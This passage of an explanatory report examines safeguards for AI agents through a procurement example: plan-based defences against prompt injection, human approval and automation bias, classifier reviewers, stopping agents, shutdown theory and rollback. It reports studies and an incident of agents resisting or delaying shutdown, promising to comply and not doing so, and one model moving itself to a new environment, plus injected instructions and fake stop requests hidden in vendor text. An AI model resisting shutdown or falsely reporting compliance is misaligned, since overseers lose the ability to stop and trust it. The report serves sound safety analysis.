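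Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Several of them also work at AI Sequrity Company. Plans average about 41 tool calls instead of 5, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups and pages it hasn't seen. Rules are also harder to write, because "Send this email to vendor B" has a clear meaning, but a click at certain coordinates could confirm an order or open an advertisement. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but may be able to steer the agent onto a harmful branch that the plan already contains. The paper's defences reduce this risk but can't eliminate it.

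### The cost in unfinished tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent directs four others.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
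| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 9 points, so small differences mean little. But multi-CaMeL clearly lowers GPT-5.5's score less (by 8 points) than GPT-4.1's (by 33). Stronger models are probably better at anticipating what a plan will need. The drop was larger on the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 66.0%.

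The performance loss is even larger for agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues' design retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. But some small open models improved by up to 19%, so planning ahead can also help a weak agent.

Tight limits can also slow an agent down. In a subset of ToolFence's tests, CaMeL took almost 13 times as long as an unprotected agent, and ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. Such delays hardly matter for a valve order due in March, but they could make a customer service agent unusable.

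Most of the failed tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. For example, if vendor B replies that the valve is out of production and suggests a newer model, an ordinary agent can look up the new part and ask for a price. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan included that possibility. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different period or machine instead, and the main agent continued with its plan without detecting the substitution.

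The trade-off may not be permanent. ToolFence lost only 2 points on AgentDojo because it can add permissions during a run, though it relies on a model's judgment to do so. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a newer design called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The manufacturer can already use a fixed plan for routine orders from known vendors with little loss of usefulness, because the steps hardly change. For unusual purchases, the plan can stop at anything unexpected and refer the case to an employee.

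## Human oversight: approval and supervision by people

A plan that refers anything unexpected to an employee helps only if the employee decides well. Human oversight has three main forms, which differ in when the person acts. With approval, the agent pauses before an action until someone allows or refuses it. With supervision, the agent works while someone watches and steps in if something looks wrong. With later review, someone checks the finished work or the log.

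Approval can prevent a harmful order. Supervision can prevent it only if the person notices in time, which is unlikely when an agent makes tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Later review cannot prevent that order, but it can reveal a pattern across hundreds of orders that is not visible in any one of them.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers' oversight included real-time monitoring and later review, but also earlier work such as setting limits and planning the task with the agent. One practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a drawback of close supervision, saying that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

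### What an overseer needs

Effective oversight requires knowledge, time, authority and a real chance of changing the outcome. A manager who approves a €16,400 valve order has to know what such valves cost, what the plant needs and how the agent chose this vendor, and needs time to check. The manager also has to be free to refuse without getting into trouble for holding up production. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve, and that companies drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

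An approval gate gives a reviewer only the chance to change the outcome, and only part of it. The agent may already have turned down vendor C before the gate holds its order to vendor B, and refusing that order won't bring back C's offer. Kaptein and colleagues similarly point out that the steps leading to an approval request may already include a violation.

Article 14 of the AI Act also calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias, but their alertness depends on the person and the workplace, and an approval gate cannot produce it.

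### Workload and false alarms

Suppose the manufacturer now runs 200 agents, and each sends 50 approval requests a day. In 30 seconds, a reviewer can read an order but not open the quotes behind it. Even at that pace, the 10,000 daily requests take about 83 hours to review. If one person can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs 14 full-time reviewers.

Suppose also that 10 of the 10,000 requests are harmful, and that reviewers catch 80% of those and wrongly stop 2% of the rest. They stop 8 harmful requests, miss 2, and stop about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of their stops (8 of 208) are correct.

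The reviewers in this example are good at their job, but most of their stops are wrong because harmful requests are so rare. Each day, a reviewer sees less than one harmful request and stops about 14 harmless ones. It would be natural for them to conclude that odd-looking requests are usually harmless and to start letting them through.

### How people behave as reviewers

The 80% figure is probably optimistic. Automation bias was well known long before language models. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without an aid missed 3%, according to the commentary *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

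The largest experiment on agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a rate of 13.6%, the manufacturer's reviewers would stop one or two of the ten harmful requests each day.

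Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their company's money. Still, studies by researchers with no such product support the same conclusion.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This suggests that a reviewer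 of valve orders needs knowledge of purchasing more than experience with agents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The study did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved, and that would justify some of the extra approvals.

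### How often people approve requests or stop being asked

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure doesn't prove rubber-stamping on its own, though it is often cited as proof. In the manufacturer's case, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was to refuse them.

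Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

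An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable picture. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to supervision, and argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

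The interruptions show that experienced users are watching, but it is less clear whether they would notice a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Software is also unusually easy to check because a user can run it, while a manager watching an agent negotiate with vendors has no equivalent test.

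### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't provide this oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. He also argues that the policies let agencies and vendors avoid accountability, for instance by shifting blame to the reviewer.

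He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. The manufacturer's equivalent of the first step would be to test its reviewers before relying on them. Few policymakers seem to have adopted the idea. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy.

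Green's evidence is a strong reason not to count a reviewer's presence as a safeguard, but a weaker reason to remove the reviewer. Kaptein and colleagues, who otherwise criticise reliance on approval, say that a person who sees the whole context can exercise judgment that no written rule can replicate. The practical problem is getting that person the right cases, with enough context and time.

### Asking only about consequential actions

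The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic estimated in its study of agent autonomy that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible. If the same share held for the manufacturer and only irreversible calls needed approval, reviewers would get 80 requests a day instead of 10,000. One person could spend five minutes on each and finish in under seven hours. If all ten harmful requests were among the 80, reviewers with the same accuracy as before would stop eight of them and only one or two harmless ones.

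The 0.8% is unlikely to apply to the procurement agent, however. Claude made the estimate from individual tool calls, and almost half of those came from software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. By that standard, every email the procurement agent sends to a vendor is irreversible, so the number of requests would be much higher.

Someone also has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and harm can build up over steps that look minor. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer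 who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

Another option is to ask people to approve plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely a matter of taste, not danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. Plan approval would suit a design like CaMeL, which writes the whole plan before the agent acts.

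### Clearer summaries

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help by assigning 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
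| Details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence summary reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

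Half the requests in the study were harmful, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand. Even so, the best screen would not solve the manufacturer's problem, because reviewing a day's 10,000 requests at 33.2 seconds each would take 92 hours. Participants using that screen also refused about 14% of harmless requests, which would mean wrongly refusing about 1,400 a day.

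A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) presents a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

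Who writes the summary also matters. Hossain and colleagues build theirs from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept. They don't show that this has happened.

### Planted test cases

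A company can mix fake harmful requests in with the real ones and count how many its reviewers stop. The gate discards any fake request they approve. Running 100 tests a day would add only 50 minutes of daily work for the manufacturer, which could then measure its reviewers' detection rate to within about 8 percentage points if the true rate is 80%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

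Tests may also keep people alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If alertness fades that fast, a few tests a day would measure attention but do little to maintain it.

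Telling people what they missed may help more. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice could explain part of the improvement, and participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. People may also learn to recognise the tests. A reviewer who always catches a fake order for 4,000 valves might still miss a real order with altered bank details, so the measured rate applies only to dangers the test writers thought of.

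### AI reviewers that escalate to people

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default for many users, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

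On the same 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised detection only to 89.6%.

Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

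*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, describes a stress test with a less favourable result, using the older model Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. The results probably differ because a command can look normal and still go further than the user wanted, and recognising this requires knowing what the user meant. Nobody has tested how well people do on the same cases.

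The rate of false alarms determines how much work is left for people. If an AI reviewer wrongly stopped 2% of the manufacturer's requests and escalated every stop, people would get about 200 cases a day, which would take under two hours at 30 seconds each. At the stress test's rate of 19.8%, they would get almost 2,000 cases and need more than 16 hours. Letting the agent try another way before a case is escalated reduces the number of cases but gives the agent more attempts to get past the reviewer.

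### Whether review by another AI is human oversight

When an AI reviewer allows a particular action, no person knows about that action, has time to consider it or can refuse it. This kind of review is runtime enforcement based on an estimate, and calling it human oversight would be misleading. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode. That is much of the mode's appeal, but it also means that people see less of what the agent does.

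The best counterargument is that people can oversee the system without seeing every action. They write the reviewer's rules, decide the cases it escalates, check a sample of what it allowed and can switch it off. Anthropic takes roughly this view when it says that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

This argument works if people do those things. The manufacturer's staff oversee the purchasing system if they sample the AI reviewer's decisions every week and change its rules when they find mistakes, but not if they install the reviewer and never check it again. In neither case has a person approved a given order, so an AI reviewer can't satisfy a rule that requires a director's signature above €10,000. For high-risk systems, Article 14 also assigns oversight to people, who would need enough information about the AI reviewer to overrule it.

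### A promise of human control without a mechanism

Governments also promise human control without specifying its form. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

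Human involvement in a decision to strike could mean that an officer studies the intelligence on each target for an hour, that an officer has five seconds to veto the strike, or that a general approved the targeting rules a year earlier. It is unclear from these public accounts which of these would be enough, which decisions the promise covers, or how either country could check the other's compliance. The promise may still be a useful start, since diplomats often agree on a principle before the details. A machine could enforce a rule that no weapon fires without a named officer's signed approval, but the rule would also have to set a minimum review time and specify what information the officer must see. Even then, nobody could guarantee that the officer had used the time or considered the information.

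## Interruption and reversal: stopping an agent and undoing its actions

A reviewer may notice a bad order only after the agent has sent it. The manufacturer then needs a technical means of stopping the agent. The agent also needs to be disposed not to resist, because a stop is less reliable if the agent works around it. The halt should leave the company's affairs in a safe state, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Someone also has to reverse what the agent has already done.

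A system can have one of these properties without the others. Ending a program takes a fraction of a second but doesn't recall emails it has already sent, and an agent that always obeys a stop command may stop halfway through a payment.

### What a stop has to reach

Agents don't reliably stop when told to. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents carry out a routine server check and sent them a halt notice after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped in none of 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it was part of a command's output, and when it was a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs.

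Munirathinam then added a small program to the loop to end the run as soon as the notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while a request alone stopped 23% on the same task. The models are old, but this result doesn't depend on the model, because nothing carries out the model's next tool call once the loop ends. Stopping is therefore an enforced property for whoever controls the loop.

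An agent's activity can extend beyond its loop, however. A full stop of the procurement agent takes five steps:

1. The gate refuses all new tool calls, and the manufacturer revokes the agent's credentials. This comes first because it also blocks parts of the agent that nobody has found yet.
2. An administrator ends the loop and any scripts it started, and switches off any software that automatically restarts crashed programs.
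3. Someone cancels the jobs the agent has left with other systems, such as an email scheduled for 6 a.m. or an order waiting for a nightly batch. These may run even after the agent's own credentials have stopped working.
4. The administrator uses the delegation records to find the agent's sub-agents and stops each one directly.
5. The administrator looks for copies on other servers and checks the logs for any activity after the stop.

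Leaving the fourth step to the agent itself would be risky. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle decisions about their own future or that of related agents. In 70% of the cases where models resisted shutting down a related agent, such as their own sub-agent, they actively interfered with the shutdown.

The third step matters because a scheduled job could also restart the agent. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports a case OpenAI disclosed in October. An internal model assisting a researcher read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing key, which it then used to move itself to the new environment. An OpenAI safety researcher said this was not misalignment, but that preparing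 for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

No known mechanism can stop every agent regardless of where it runs, and the manufacturer has much less power to stop one on someone else's machine. If an employee runs the agent on a private laptop, or a vendor's agent has taken over part of the task, the manufacturer can cut off access to its own systems, but only the machine's owner can end the process. A vendor that doesn't check for revoked tokens may also keep accepting the agent's token until it expires. If a stranger runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the manufacturer may have no credential to revoke.

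### Halting in a safe state

Suppose the agent is stopped after its payment request has reached the bank but before the bank has replied. The manufacturer's books show an unpaid invoice, although the bank may already have sent the money. Sending the request again could pay the vendor twice.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't take effect, repeating the action changes nothing, or the receiving system discards duplicates. A unique reference number on each payment meets the last condition if the bank rejects a second request with the same number. The agent's software has to record the number before sending the request, or the number will be lost when the agent is stopped.

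Under Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt notices, the agent should complete only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, then report what it did. This is sensible for an agent that is working properly, but it gives an attacker more time if one has taken over the agent. A safer design has the gate refuse new calls, let the current one finish, and give a person a list of all calls without a recorded reply.

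Someone also has to define "safe" for each task. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) assumes a definition in its mathematical model and notes that finding an adequate one is itself a difficult problem. For buying valves, a workable definition might be that every order is in the books and every payment has a known result. A program can check both if the bank and the vendors answer its queries.

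### The off-switch game

Whether an agent has a reason to accept being switched off depends on what it expects to gain from continuing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can take an action at once and bypass human control, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the procurement agent is considering an order that is worth +10 to the manufacturer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

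- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who knows the order's value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The person allows the order if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring avoids the loss. Deferring is worth 4 more than the next best option, and this difference is the agent's incentive to leave the off switch alone.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The agent aims to maximise value for the person but is unsure what the person values. The person chooses correctly, waiting has no downside, and the agent has no other way to find out whether the order is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another way to find out might disable the switch, learn the answer that way and then decide for itself.

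The agent has no incentive to defer when it is certain of the order's value. If it is certain that the order is worth 10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, unless the person might make a mistake, in which case deferring is worth less.

Human error also weakens the incentive of an uncertain agent. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, deferring is worth

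0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 40%. For an agent that is 95% sure the order is good, e must be below 5%. In this example, the agent gains from deferring only if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be if it acted alone.

Rubber-stamping has a similar effect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the manager stopped bad orders at that rate and allowed every good one, deferring would be worth about 2.5, only slightly more than acting without asking.

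*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an agent too uncertain reduces the value it produces. Current language models aren't built to calculate the value of accepting a stop. The game explains what could give an agent a reason to accept one, but it doesn't provide a method for building such an agent.

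### Corrigibility and the shutdown theorems

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. It must tolerate being changed or switched off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures or report them, and must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it and any agents it creates.

They doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent accept being stopped. For example, an agent that has to maximise people's satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them might investigate which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the facts its goal depends on, but not about whether the goal itself is a mistake.

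Their paper examines whether a suitable reward for shutting down could solve the problem. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 to guarantee either that someone presses the button or that nobody does.

| Reward for shutting down when someone presses the button | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of preventing the press | Value of causing the press |
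|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

If the reward is too low, the agent stops people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent gets them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving until they do. The agent has no reason to interfere only if the reward matches the value of continuing. But an agent that doesn't care whether someone presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working. None of the paper's proposals met all of its requirements.

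*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three more general theorems about agents that act as if they had preferences. Each theorem has technical conditions, such as transitive preferences (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The theorem's assumptions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and isn't averse to the act of interfering with the button.

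The second suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer whether it runs for a short or a long time. If each run can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. An agent that can compare any two outcomes can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

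According to the third theorem, an agent that will sacrifice something now for a larger gain later will in some cases also make a sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. More patient agents will sacrifice more.

An agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must therefore violate at least one condition. Thornley is exploring agents that can't compare every pair of outcomes, and so have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to lack this preference. In small grid games, the agents chose almost at random between run lengths and did nearly as well as possible within whichever length they had.

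Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In one of his examples, an agent can collect more coins by prolonging the game. An ordinary agent always prolongs it, but Cullen and colleagues' agent does so only about half the time, however many coins it gives up. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss.

He also argues that the first theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent learns from a request that continuing may do harm, and if it gives weight to people's wishes, it may prefer to comply once asked. Thornley would reply that nobody can yet confirm that training has made an aversion to interfering with the button strong and general enough. The dispute therefore depends partly on how trained models respond to requests.

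*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite approach of making shutdown the agent's final goal. An agent that escaped control would then switch itself off. The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent could manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper presents this problem as less serious than it sounds.

### Whether current models accept shutdown

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who first reported it in 2025. According to Thorstad, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

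An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply. The original result therefore seems to come mostly from a conflict between the instructions to finish the problems and to shut down. Such conflicts are still a practical concern because every working agent has a task to finish.

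*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. A model could check the request's digital signature before deciding whether to comply. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models didn't follow 0.8% of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. Some models refused even after confirming the signature. In the developer sessions, 61% of the refusals and delays came after a successful check. Kimi K3, for example, postponed one shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work.

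Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they planted fake shutdown requests in files the agents read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't follow a real request, signature available | Didn't follow a real request, no signature | Stopped for a fake request, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
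| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, models that ignore fake stop requests also tend to ignore more real ones. With a more compliant model, a dishonest vendor could halt the purchase by hiding a stop request in its quote. This is another reason to send the stop to the loop, where no vendor's text can trigger it.

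Zhang and colleagues found much more resistance. They ran 6,944 simulated episodes with 15 models, and in 26.4% of them agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with resistance, the user didn't get the outcome they needed.

The main difference between the two studies is that Biyani and colleagues gave their agents an order, while Zhang and colleagues left the decision to the agents, usually in scenarios that gave them several reasons to resist. Zhang and colleagues also counted as resistance some behaviour that may be reasonable. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61% of episodes, often by just handing the decision back to the person.

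When agents resisted, they cited their own fate as the reason in 37% of episodes and the task in 30%. Agents resisted and the required outcome didn't happen in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion, compared with 12% when they faced restriction. But agents resisted at least as often when a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%), so a large part of what looks like self-preservation is an effort to protect the work.

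In 35% of the resisting episodes, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. A manufacturer that asks an agent to give up its access to the ordering system should therefore check the system's records instead of relying on the agent's reply. Revoking the access directly is better, because an agent's willingness to stop can still only be estimated.

### Snapshots, transactions and compensation

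Stopping an agent leaves its earlier actions in place. Engineers have three main ways to reverse them, all older than language models.

A snapshot is a saved copy of data that someone can restore later. It works well for files, databases and the agent's own memory. But if other agents have changed the same database since the snapshot, restoring it erases their changes too.

A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this to stretches of an agent's work, which become final only if they meet the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back their effects or compensates for them.

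A compensating action offsets an effect that the company can't erase, as a refund offsets a payment. In a saga, a pattern from 1980s database research, each step has a compensating action. Suppose the procurement agent reserves a budget, places an order and books a delivery, and then finds that the valves don't fit. The system works backwards, cancelling the delivery, then cancelling the order, then releasing the budget.

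*GoEX* (2024) was an early system of this kind for language models. It lets people review an action after the model has carried it out and undo it if necessary. It is also designed to limit the possible damage in advance when undoing an action might not work.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that handle longer tasks. SagaLLM, from 2025, writes the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS, from 2026, keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate undo agent reverts a batch depending on a measure of the problem's severity. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs. The model can get either wrong, and a wrong cancellation number, for example, could cancel another customer's order.

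*Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which it can roll back, from effects that outside people or systems can see. It delays, audits or compensates for those visible effects.

Rolling back an agent can also create new errors. If the manufacturer restores the agent's memory to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent may pay it again or reuse an approval that the first payment had already used up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a prototype called ACRFence that guards against these errors by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects, which the restoration does not erase.

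There is little evidence that such systems can reverse real outside effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back, and that none measured how well a system reverses a tool's outside effects once the permission behind them has lapsed. A buyer should ask a vendor to interrupt test runs at random points and report how often the system restored everything to a correct state, including the records held by banks and suppliers.

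Rollback is an enforced property for data the company controls and has saved. Compensation is usually only estimated, because it depends on the other party. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that any rule permitting an action with side effects also specify a compensating action. It acknowledges that some effects have no compensating action, and that compensation is hard when several agents work at the same time.

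### Which purchasing actions can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by how far someone can reverse their effect on the world. It counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost would be prohibitive. The procurement agent's actions can be sorted along the same lines:

| Action | Class | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing quotes | Nothing to reverse | None needed |
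| Writing notes in memory or drafting an order | Reversible | Restore the earlier version |
| Reserving a budget | Reversible | Release the budget |
| Sending a purchase order | Compensable | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Paying an invoice | Compensable | Ask for a refund |
| Asking a vendor for a quote | Irreversible, usually harmless | Send a correction |
| Telling vendor B what vendor A charges | Irreversible | None |

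The class can change with time. A vendor may cancel an order for free in the first hour and refuse once it has cut the metal. The class can also depend on the recipient, since a payment that would be compensable with an honest vendor is not compensable if it went to a fraudster who has emptied the account.

A short delay can make some actions easier to undo. If the mail server holds each of the agent's emails for ten minutes, stopping the agent within that time can still cancel them, including an email that reveals vendor A's price. The delay does little harm when the valves are due in March, but the manufacturer could lose an offer that expires in five minutes.

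## Behavioural change and the combined effects of many agents

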